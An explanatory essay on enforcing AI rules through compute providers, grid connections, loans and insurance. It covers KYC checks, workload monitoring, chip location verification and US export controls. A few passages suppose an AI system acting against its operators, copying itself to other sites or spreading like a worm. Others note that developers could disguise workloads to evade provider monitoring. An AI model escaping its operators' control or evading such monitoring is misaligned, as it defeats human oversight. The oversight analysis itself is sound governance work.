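# Data centres, electricity, insurance and capital markets as levers for enforcing AI rules

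## How AI in a virtual economy depends on buildings, electricity, money and insurance

Running AI at scale takes buildings full of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity, the money to pay for both, and insurance. Governments have authority over the companies and public bodies that control these inputs, so some proposals would use the inputs to enforce rules on AI. A developer that broke a safety law might lose its rented chips, grid connection, loan or insurance cover. The proposals apply to companies that build AI models and to AI agents, which are programs that use a model to do things such as buy, book and negotiate without a person approving each step.

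AI agents make rules harder to enforce. A court can fine a shopkeeper or send bailiffs to the shop, but an agent has no premises or property of its own. Whoever runs it can copy it in seconds and start the copy in another country. The operator may still be legally liable, but authorities would have to find the operator to enforce that liability.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a group at Google DeepMind, examines what happens when very many such agents deal with one another. It calls the result a virtual agent economy, or "sandbox economy", meaning a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact. The paper classifies these economies by origin and permeability. An economy is intentional if someone builds it for a purpose, such as safe experiments, and emergent if it grows as people and firms take up agents. Permeability is how far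 events inside the agents' markets affect the human economy outside, and the reverse. A walled-off test market with its own currency would be intentional and nearly impermeable, while agents that book real hotels with real money would be emergent and permeable. Tomašev and colleagues concede that, at the extreme, an emergent and permeable economy is just AI agents taking part in the ordinary economy. They expect this kind of economy to develop unless somebody changes course.

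Suppose two agents, acting for different people, ask a third agent to book the same holiday room on the same date. One accepts payment from the other to give up the room, then spends the payment on another task for its user. A single booking like this is no cause for alarm, but agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. Tomašev and colleagues, who give this example, conclude that people will often be unable to supervise agents in real time and that guardrails have to be in place beforehand. They cite as a warning the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs, far simpler than today's agents, are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices.

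The analogy is suggestive, but unlike a stock exchange, an agent economy that grew up by accident has no operator who can halt trading. Tomašev and colleagues note that no single actor controls how permeable it is. Most of their remedies (auctions, special currencies and credentials for agents) work inside the market. Rules could instead be enforced through the buildings, electricity, money and insurance that the market depends on.

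### One booking, traced to the ground

Suppose the agent that gets the room uses an OpenAI model, and its request goes to the data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas. The agent is a language model joined to an ordinary program that keeps the model running and on its task. The program is small and could run almost anywhere, but to decide whether to raise the bid, it has to send text to the model and wait for an answer.

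AI models need specialised chips to answer requests. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one running copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, and that a service in high demand needs thousands. The chips sit in servers, and the servers sit in racks that supply power and a network connection. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, reports in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) that Oracle owns the chips at the Abilene site and OpenAI uses them. It estimates that the site has cost $31.2 billion so far.

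The buildings belong to still other companies. Blue Owl, an investment firm, and Crusoe, a data-centre developer, are funding eight of them through a $15 billion joint venture, and one large cloud company has leased the whole campus long-term, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis in *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025).

Electricity enters through a substation, which lowers the voltage, and then passes through a distributor to the racks and the cooling plant. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes the usual backup as batteries for the first minutes of a power cut, then diesel generators. Abilene also has 300 megawatts of generation on site. Engineers call this behind-the-meter power because it does not pass through the public grid.

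The property-news service CoStar reported that lenders led by JPMorgan provided a $7.1 billion construction loan towards the second phase, which covers six of the eight buildings. Construction lenders ordinarily require the borrower to insure the works and the finished building, and business customers often require their suppliers to carry liability cover. Insurance on the building pays for fire or storm damage, but not for harm an agent does to a hotel's booking system. Any cover for that harm would be in a separate policy held by the agent's developer or by the business that put the agent to work.

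Companies further down this chain have more control over the hardware but know less about the agent. OpenAI may have a record of the exchange over the room. Oracle knows who its customer is but may not know what that customer's customers are doing. Nobody at JPMorgan will know about the hotel. So a rule that relies on the lender or the power company also needs a way to tell them that a violation has occurred.

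### What makes an input usable for enforcement

Sastry and colleagues compare how easily a government could control each ingredient of AI: computing capacity (compute), data, algorithms and skilled people. Only compute scores high on all four of the properties they consider.

Compute is detectable. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, AI supercomputers drew up to dozens of megawatts. The biggest sites now draw more than a thousand, which makes them even harder to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how outsiders find them. Analysts search satellite images for large cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation, then look up the air-quality, water and building permits. For one Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

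Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. It deliberately leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, and it also lacks some smaller or more obscure sites that nobody has found. Satellite images can locate a building but can't show who is renting the machines inside, which is often secret. Finding out requires the owner's cooperation or a law that compels it.

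Compute is also excludable, meaning that its holder can keep others from using it, most crudely by unplugging the chip from the network or the power supply. And a chip doing one job cannot do another at the same time. Software has neither feature. Once someone has published an algorithm or the file containing a trained model, others can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method.

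Their third property is that compute is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and where they have no count, electricity gives an estimate. Nvidia's GB200 draws 1,200 watts per chip, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, against 700 for the older H100. The chip is only part of the load. By the reckoning of Epoch AI, the rest of the server multiplies the figure by 1.53, switches and other computing equipment by a further 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by 1.4. For a site that can draw 100 megawatts in total:

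100,000,000 W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4) ≈ 34,000 chips

If the 100 megawatts is the power for the computing equipment alone, known in the industry as IT power, the last factor doesn't apply and the answer is about 48,000. An official who reads "100 MW" in a planning application needs to know which of the two the applicant means.

The last of the four is concentration. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML produces. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Pilz and Heim put Amazon's share of the market for rented computing in 2023 at 34%, Microsoft's at 21% and Google's at 11%.

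These properties were chosen with chips in mind, and electricity, money and insurance call for two more. First, the input must be hard to replace within the time that matters. Every data centre needs cleaners, but it can replace a cleaning contractor within days. Money may not meet this test, because one bank's dollars work as well as another's, so a refusal from one lender hurts only if the others refuse too. Second, the holder must have the right, under law and contract, to withdraw the input for cause. A power company may be physically able to cut off a data centre's electricity but have no lawful ground for doing so because of something an AI agent did.

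A chokepoint is an input that an activity needs, that few parties control and that is hard to replace quickly. It becomes a lever only when someone can lawfully grant it, attach conditions to it or withdraw it based on how its user behaves.

### Why a shortage is not a lever

A shortage of electricity or data centres doesn't by itself enforce AI rules, though writers on AI often confuse shortage with enforcement because the industry's shortages are real. MUFG's *Inflection Point for AI Expansion Has Shifted to Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) ranks energy as a tighter limit on AI's growth than chips, and gives a lead time of 24 months for building the power, cooling and other infrastructure that Nvidia's Rubin chips require. This is a bank's market commentary, not a measurement, but if it is right, a developer waits two years for a site whether it runs every safety test or skips them.

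A constraint on an input enforces a rule only if the developer would get the input by complying. Other constraints may still slow AI down, which some people want for its own sake.

A shortage can still strengthen an existing lever. While spare capacity is scarce, a developer that loses its place in one data centre will struggle to find another, so the threat of losing it is more effective. The threat weakens once supply catches up with demand.

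### Before building, during operation, in an emergency

Whoever controls a data centre's buildings, electricity, money or insurance can use that control to enforce AI rules at different stages of the data centre's life, but the four are not equally useful at each stage.

| Input | Permission before building | Conditions during operation | Interruption in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Building, water and air-quality permits | Rules on which customers the operator may serve | Suspending a customer or shutting down machines |
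| Electricity | Interconnection: the study, agreement and construction that join a large user to the grid | Terms of supply | Curtailment: cutting the customer's use on instruction, for a limited time |
| Finance | The decision to lend or invest | Covenants: promises in a loan contract whose breach gives the lender rights | Refusing to pay out the rest of a loan, which takes effect slowly |
| Insurance | Underwriting: the insurer's assessment of whether to cover a risk, and on what terms | Policy conditions, reviewed at renewal | Nothing that stops a machine |

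Before construction, the applicant still needs permission, so whoever grants it can ask for a lot. But with a two-year lead time, a refusal at the end of 2026 does not reduce computing capacity until the end of 2028, and it does not affect agents already running.

Conditions that apply during operation can cover existing data centres, but someone has to check that the operator is meeting them. For example, a loan covenant against serving unlicensed AI developers is of little use to a lender that cannot see who is using the chips.

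Only interrupting power or computing service could work at anything close to the speed of a flash crash. A large site can run many jobs at once and divide its machines among several users, so cutting power to the building stops all of them along with the offender. Backup batteries and generators may also delay the shutdown. The company that operates the chips can suspend one customer while the rest carry on.

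### The present scale

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power as of November 2026. Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts and Abilene with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch's data centre estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times out of five, so the order of the top three is uncertain. At Epoch's rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, equipment and construction cost about $39 billion for New Carlisle and $3.8 billion for a 100-megawatt site.

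Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand of about 31. Actual consumption is lower because the chips do not all run at full load at the same time. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that all the world's data centres, for AI and everything else, consumed about 45 gigawatts, or 1 to 2% of global electricity.

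The spending is on a similar scale. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect in 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. Most of it goes on chips and data centres. At Amazon, Google and Meta, capital expenditure now exceeds the cash left from sales after running costs. The three companies had a combined $36.4 billion left after running costs and investment in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45.2 billion short a year later, according to Financial Times figures relayed by Finance.ua in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Companies that once paid for their data centres out of profits are therefore turning to outside investors, who can set terms. Alphabet, Google's parent, has planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta $95 billion with backing from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and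 Broadcom.

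## The case for enforcing AI rules at the data centre

Governments learn most of what they know about the training and testing of advanced AI from the companies that do it. Those companies have reasons to leave things out, and a regulator who doubts a report has few ways to check it, since the model is a file and the company wrote up the test results itself. A data centre gives the regulator another source of evidence. It is often run by a different company from the one training the model, and that company already meters its customers' usage for billing.

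The founding statement of the case is a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI at the time. They list three things governments could gain from controlling compute. The first is visibility, for example by making cloud companies and developers report the computing used for training, or by keeping an international register of AI chips. The second is allocation, such as giving more compute to research a government wants to encourage. The third is enforcement. Chip makers could limit the networking between chips so that nobody can join them into a cluster above a certain size, or a risky training run could need several parties' consent before it starts. The co-authors disagree about which of these would be desirable, and they say some ideas still need basic research. They also want governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

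The argument for the data centre as a lever rests on visibility and enforcement, since a government can allocate computing capacity without enforcing any rule. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers, the companies that own or rent out data-centre computing capacity, monitor use and cut off access.

Governments already give private companies this kind of job. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. Banks ask customers about odd payments and report the suspicious ones. Far fewer companies can host a frontier developer (one that trains the most capable models of the day) than can offer a bank account, and each typically serves several AI firms, so a regulator would have few companies to deal with. Only customers using computing at large scale would come under scrutiny, which would exclude a university renting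 forty chips. Heim and colleagues also think rented computing is easier to govern than exported hardware, because a provider can adjust a customer's access at any time, while an exporter has little control over a chip after shipping it.

### The provider's four jobs

Heim and colleagues give compute providers the roles of securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

Security matters for enforcement because a thief who copies a model can run it on machines in another jurisdiction. The provider looks after the locks, guards, firmware and firewalls, while the developer looks after its own staff, access permissions and data. Heim and colleagues judge that if both are careful, the model is probably safe from opportunists but almost certainly not from state-backed hackers. They suggest that governments set security standards by law, as the US does for data centres that hold health records.

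Providers already keep most of the necessary records, logging who rented which machines and for how long. A legal duty would specify what they must keep and who may see it, so that investigators could trace a system involved in an accident back to the company that trained it.

Verification takes more effort because the provider has to compare what a customer said with what the machines did. Suppose a law requires developers to report any single training run above a certain size, and a developer says it is training several small models. The provider can check whether the machines behaved as if they were running one large job. The provider can also enforce rules by withholding computing power until a developer proves it has the required approval, or by cutting off a developer that breaks a rule.

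Heim and colleagues deliberately separate verification from enforcement. A provider may have to cut off a customer because of police intelligence it could not have gathered itself, and a violation it does discover may call for a penalty other than a shutdown.

### A customer asks for 60,000 chips

Suppose a developer wants to rent 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. By Heim and colleagues' estimate, this is about what it takes to perform 10²⁶ operations, the size at which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report a training run. The calculation multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the share of that speed they reach in practice (34% is the assumption) and by the time. Taking the H100's peak as roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second:

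60,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

At that speed, about 38,000 chips would be enough, so the estimate is somewhat high, but the customer is above the threshold either way.

Before handing over the machines, the provider runs a know-your-customer check to establish who the customer is and sometimes what the service is for. The provider has the customer's name, billing address, bank details and the internet addresses used to log in, though customers can fake much of this. Orders this large are rare enough that the provider can investigate each customer as banks investigate risky clients, even commissioning an intelligence report on the company's ultimate owner. It also asks the customer to declare what the cluster is for and, if the law requires developers to notify the government of such a run, to prove that they have done so.

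Once the job is running, the provider knows a lot about it. Heim and colleagues pieced together the following from interviews with providers and from their privacy policies.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, login locations | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
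| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some do | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| The customer's code, data and training settings | No, by design | No need to |

The billing record alone is enough to work out the maximum computation a customer could have run. Someone who rented 500 chips for a week has not trained a frontier model, whatever code they ran. If a customer rents 60,000 chips, the provider has to work out whether they are training a model or serving one to users. Training keeps the chips steadily busy and produces regular patterns of traffic between them, with little going out to the internet. Serving a model involves constantly exchanging data over the internet.

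Researchers have tried to automate this judgement. One group used an MIT collection of records from more than 3,000 jobs to build software that told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues cite the result but don't rely on it heavily. Researchers in studies like this one mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and commercial data centres are messier. An error rate of 5% may also be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government. A developer with something to hide might also change the pattern.

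The provider cannot see what the model is learning. Without reading the customer's code and data, it can't tell whether the training data included genetic sequences or whether the developer ran a legally required safety test. Providers promise not to read that material except to keep the machines working or when the law compels them to.

Heim and colleagues suggest that trusted execution environments, a feature of newer chips including the H100, might offer a way round this. These are protected parts of the processor that can confirm which program ran without revealing the program itself. A developer might use one to prove that it ran a particular test. But in 2024 nobody had fully validated the technique for this purpose in commercial data centres. A provider could confirm that a large training run had taken place, but not that the developer had done it safely.

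The provider would usually keep its records private and hand them over when the law required. If the machines' behaviour didn't match the declaration, it would ask the customer to explain and, if the explanation was inadequate, refer the case to the regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest a central authority in the US Department of Commerce for this role. For very large runs, the law might require a report every time.

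Ending the service is technically the easy part, since providers control their customers' accounts and already close some of them. They can also reduce the number of machines a customer uses, stop one job, or slow it down until an approval comes through. But they can't single out one model without looking at the customer's code or data. This is a problem for the proposal, because one of the uses that Heim and colleagues give for enforcement is disabling an AI system that spreads from machine to machine like a computer worm. It is also a problem for policing agents. If an agent that used OpenAI's models at Abilene began defrauding hotels, Oracle could cut off OpenAI's machines there, but this would also stop many agents that had done nothing wrong. Oracle would need OpenAI's help to stop only the agent committing fraud.

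The provider would also need legal backing. When Heim and colleagues wrote, the US government had no explicit authority to make providers halt a foreign customer's training run because someone might later misuse the model. Its powers were even weaker when the customer was American.

### What the law asks of compute providers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud companies in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The companies and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report foreigners who trained large models that might be useful for cyberattacks. The government could also make them restrict accounts, or whole countries, with a record of malicious cyber activity. The checks would not apply to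 American customers. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from CSET at Georgetown University, pointed out that the rule would also miss foreign cloud companies, over which BIS had no jurisdiction, and advised BIS to define a "large" model by the compute used to train it.

The reports on training runs rested on Biden's AI order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks rest on an older order, from January 2021, and on a national emergency that the president extended in March 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026). AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the identity-check rule as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which draws on a copy from March 2025.

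Customer checks entered US law through export controls on 19 November 2026. From 2023, companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, even through third countries, but they could apparently rent time on such chips in those countries. Data centres were built in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries to provide this service, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

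Under the new rule, anyone who supplies such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The job that takes 60,000 chips 90 days would take 750 chips almost 20 years, so the rule covers customers far below the frontier.

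A supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), and the rule also covers using the machines to train or supply models for companies in the listed countries. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the matter before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

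The duty also applies after the chips are sold. A data centre in Thailand that bought chips for local customers and began renting them to a Chinese company a year later would need a licence at that point if it was above the limit. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. Renting through a middleman also counts, so operators may have to find out who their customers' customers are, and their existing contracts may not entitle them to ask, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

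This rule is a useful precedent for supporters of enforcement at the data centre because it combines a numerical threshold with ownership checks, records and a duty that continues after the chip is installed. A rule about AI safety could use the same methods. But this rule governs the data centre's choice of customers, and whether it applies depends on where the customer's parent company has its headquarters. An American developer that skips every safety test is unaffected, and a Chinese developer can't regain access to computing by testing more carefully.

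Its legal footing is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside export law because the seller ships nothing to the user. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had also pressed Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed the extra authority. The House passed that bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but by mid-November the Senate had not passed it. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already banned the rentals. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

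Nvidia has indicated that it won't sell chips to customers who rent more than half of theirs to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited by ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If so, a private supplier is using its control over chip supply to restrict what customers do with the chips, though under the threat of legislation.

Governments elsewhere have put duties on data centres for other purposes. The EU requires those with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, installed power and data traffic. Heim and colleagues describe this as environmental reporting, but a regulator could use the same figures to look for large AI sites. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies, including compute providers, to assist intelligence work when the state directs them to. That could give Beijing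 access to a provider's records, but the law does not specify which AI systems providers should refuse. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

### Keeping track of the chips

US policy on AI chip exports has changed direction several times in 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for exports of certain chips to China and Macau with case-by-case review. In March the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

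The November rule tightened controls again by adding licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also formally scrapped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that officials had never enforced. A developer deciding where to build over several years can't assume that any of this will last.

Congress may address some of this in law. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include three bills in the annual defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the Match Act would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The White House had added provisions on overseas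 data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

The third, the Chip Security Act, matters most for enforcement at the data centre because it concerns what happens to chips after they are sold. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none in March. Accounts conflict on whether it requires location checks. The version the committee approved did not force manufacturers to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, and it let them count some existing security practices towards compliance, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). But the bill's supporters in Congress say it requires the Commerce Department to put location verification in place, in a statement relayed in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act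 to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Under either account, companies would have to report chips they believe have been diverted.

The technology to check a chip's location exists. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the signal, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. Its developers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

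A system demonstrated on cooperative machines still needs work before it can withstand smugglers. Even a perfect check would only establish where a chip is. The Malaysian chip might be where it should be and still be used by a company in Shenzhen, or be running a model that its developer never tested.

### When provider and developer are one company

At the frontier, the compute provider and the AI developer are often the same company or close partners, which makes the provider less useful as an independent source of information about the developer. Google builds data centres for its own AI products, and Meta mostly keeps its computing capacity for itself. Anthropic has close financial ties to Amazon, its partner at New Carlisle. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both profit from fast progress.

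The proposed rules would treat computing for internal use the same as rented computing, so Google could not avoid a reporting duty by saying that it has no customer. But Google would still be reporting on itself, and the reason for involving the computing provider was to get a second source of information.

Outside oversight could fill the gap. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, extra reporting, protection for whistleblowers and licences that compute providers could lose. In the longer run, antitrust law might limit the partnerships. An inspector at a Google site could use the same evidence as an independent provider, because the chips, running hours, power draw and network traffic are there whoever owns the building. The inspector would, however, have to visit often enough and know what to look for, which would be difficult. Heim and colleagues expect that governments would need more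 staff. Transformer already describes BIS as so short of resources that it has found cracking down on chip smuggling almost impossible.

In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected for export-control violations, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House had not yet voted on it. Under the bill, an engineer could claim the reward for reporting illegal chip shipments, but not for reporting a hidden training run in a data centre that obtained its chips legally.

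Reports from chip suppliers offer another check on a company that owns its data centres, and the November rule already requires them for some exports. American-owned companies can receive advanced chips in the five newly controlled countries without a licence if the exporter files monthly reports listing the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. If Microsoft equips a data centre in Singapore with Nvidia chips, BIS should learn how many were shipped there without relying on Microsoft's word. The reports supply a small part of the chip register that Sastry and colleagues described, but they don't cover chips that stay in the United States, where the largest AI sites are.

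Reports from chip suppliers are also less useful when a developer designs its own chips. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites JPMorgan figures showing that Nvidia's share of leading AI developers' future computing agreements has fallen to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025. JPMorgan attributes the fall to developers' interest in their own chips and in Nvidia's competitors.

The factory that makes the chips is still usually a separate company, though, and US rules already impose obligations on factories. In January 2025 BIS introduced reporting duties, a customer vetting form and lists of approved chip designers, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). The rules are meant to keep advanced chips from China, but a government could also ask the factory for an independent count of the chips going to Google.

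Strict rules in one country also encourage developers to move to another, a problem an international agreement would address. Heim and colleagues propose a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates countries' rules against money laundering. Members might reserve access to advanced chips for countries that oversee their compute providers properly. The plan depends on the US and its allies keeping their lead in making chips, and some governments may prefer to attract business with looser rules, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. Heim and colleagues leave the question of how countries would verify one another's compliance to later research.

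The location checks demonstrated on H100s could help, since they need no inspector in the building. The November rule resembles the club in that the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions. But the United States sets those terms alone, and they give other countries no way to check what American developers do at home. A country that opened its own data centres to inspection would probably want to inspect those in New Carlisle and Abilene in return.

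## The case for attaching conditions to electricity

Even a company like Google, which owns its data centres and the models running in them, usually gets its electricity from somebody else. Before a large data centre can run on grid power, a utility has to agree to connect it, and the connection agreement sets how much power the site may draw and when the utility may interrupt it. Governments could add AI-safety terms to that agreement. A developer that refused an audit might then wait longer for power, get less of it or lose it first in an emergency.

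The idea is still closer to a list of places where a rule could attach than to a policy ready for a vote. Electricity is also a weaker chokepoint than chips, because anyone with fuel and a turbine can generate it. The case for adding electricity controls to other controls is that they would fail for different reasons. For example, a hacker who broke into a developer's monitoring software would not gain control of a manually operated circuit breaker. An AI system acting against its operators would still need power, cooling and the cooperation of staff. Getting these would take time in which people might notice, though this is conjecture and does not hold if the system can copy itself to another site.

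### Terms for a 200-megawatt site

Suppose a company wants 200 megawatts for a new data centre. In its application, it would have to disclose who owns the site, who the main customers are, whether the machines will train or serve frontier models, and how much backup generation the site will have. An independent auditor would then check the answers.

An AI-safety or cybersecurity agency, not the utility's engineers, would judge whether a model is safe and issue a certificate. The utility would only need to see the certificate. Utilities already rely on other authorities in this way. In many places they won't turn on a new building's permanent supply until a local electrical or fire inspector has approved it.

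A company with a certificate might get a faster connection, more megawatts or a promise of uninterrupted supply, while one without might get a smaller connection that the utility could interrupt. Once connected, the site would have to report new chips, new major customers and new classes of model, because a building can look the same from outside while the models inside become much more dangerous. The electricity industry has some practice at continuing checks, since North American reliability authorities enforce cybersecurity standards on the grid through audits, spot checks and self-reports. Those checks cover the grid's own equipment, not what customers compute.

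In an emergency, the government could order a data centre's power cut while investigators checked whether it was, for example, the source of a cyberattack. The law would need to settle beforehand who may give the order, on what evidence, and how long the cut may last. Officials would also need to know what else runs there, since a hospital or a bank might depend on it.

Ordinary curtailment could produce much of that list. An operator that agrees to cut a data centre's power use when the grid is short has to work out which jobs can wait. It can usually pause model training for an afternoon, but not a service that answers doctors' questions. Google has signed agreements with US utilities to cut up to 1 gigawatt of data-centre demand at critical times, so it has presumably done some of this sorting.

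### From application to energisation

The details and sometimes the order of the steps vary by utility, but a large user generally connects to the grid as follows.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides | Possible AI condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer names the site, the megawatts and the date | Utility | Declare the operator, main customers and type of AI work |
| Study | Engineers model whether the grid can carry the new load | Utility and grid operator | An AI agency reviews the declaration at the same time |
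| Deposit | The developer puts down money to show that it is serious | Utility, under its regulator's rules | Lose the deposit for a false declaration |
| Upgrade | The utility builds lines, transformers or a substation | Utility, with the regulator settling who pays | Certified sites go first |
| Agreement | Both sides sign terms on capacity, price and curtailment | Utility and customer, within the regulator's rules | Accept audits, report changes, obey shutdown orders |
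| Energisation | The utility turns on the supply | Utility, once inspectors release the site | No certificate, no power |

A refusal at energisation would hurt the developer most, since it has by then paid for the building and perhaps the chips. But the agreement is the better place for most conditions because it still binds the company after the power is on. By that time, a declaration made at the application stage may be years out of date.

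Utilities are already rewriting these stages for data centres, mainly because developers file speculative requests for sites they may never build. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that special tariffs for large users and other measures against such requests are taking shape, although a public backlash and shifting state policies complicate these efforts. An AI condition would therefore be added to rules that are already changing.

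None of the parties in the third column has an obvious right to refuse to supply electricity on AI safety grounds. US state regulators deal mainly with reliability and fair prices, and utilities generally have a duty to serve customers who meet the published terms. A legislature would probably have to make AI safety a ground for refusing or curtailing supply, and name the agency that decides whether a site has met the standard.

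### What a year without power costs

The strongest support for attaching conditions to electricity comes from work on how to attract data centres. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries, including construction, chips, electricity, staff, taxes and revenue over twelve years. It estimates that a US site is worth about $10 billion over its life and that setbacks would reduce that by the following amounts.

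| Change to the US site | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| Three-month delay | about $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

So a year's delay hurts more than a doubled electricity price. Under the model's main assumptions, electricity costs less than 5% of the site's revenue, whereas a delay postpones all of that revenue, which is nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and his co-authors that a company with power available for its chips will find customers "whatever the power costs".

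The comparison depends on the size of the price rise, though. Going by the two rises in the table, each further increase of 50% of today's price costs about $220 million. A price about 2.25 times today's would therefore hurt as much as a year's delay, and a tripled price would hurt much more. A government can use price as a lever if it is prepared to raise it that far.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative. They worked mostly from public data in an industry that keeps many of its figures private, and they trust the trends more than any one number. Even if a year's delay cost half what they estimate, it would probably still cost far more than a safety audit.

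The model also gives governments reason to offer speed as a reward. With a one-year delay, the United States falls from second to fifth among the ten countries, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A country that added a year of safety review would drive projects away, or push developers to generate their own power, which can save a year or more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster approval for projects that meet criteria such as using clean energy or investing in the grid. They don't propose safety audits as a criterion, but an audit could work the same way. If a saved month is worth about as much as a lost one, connecting three months early would be worth about $178 million to a 100-megawatt site.

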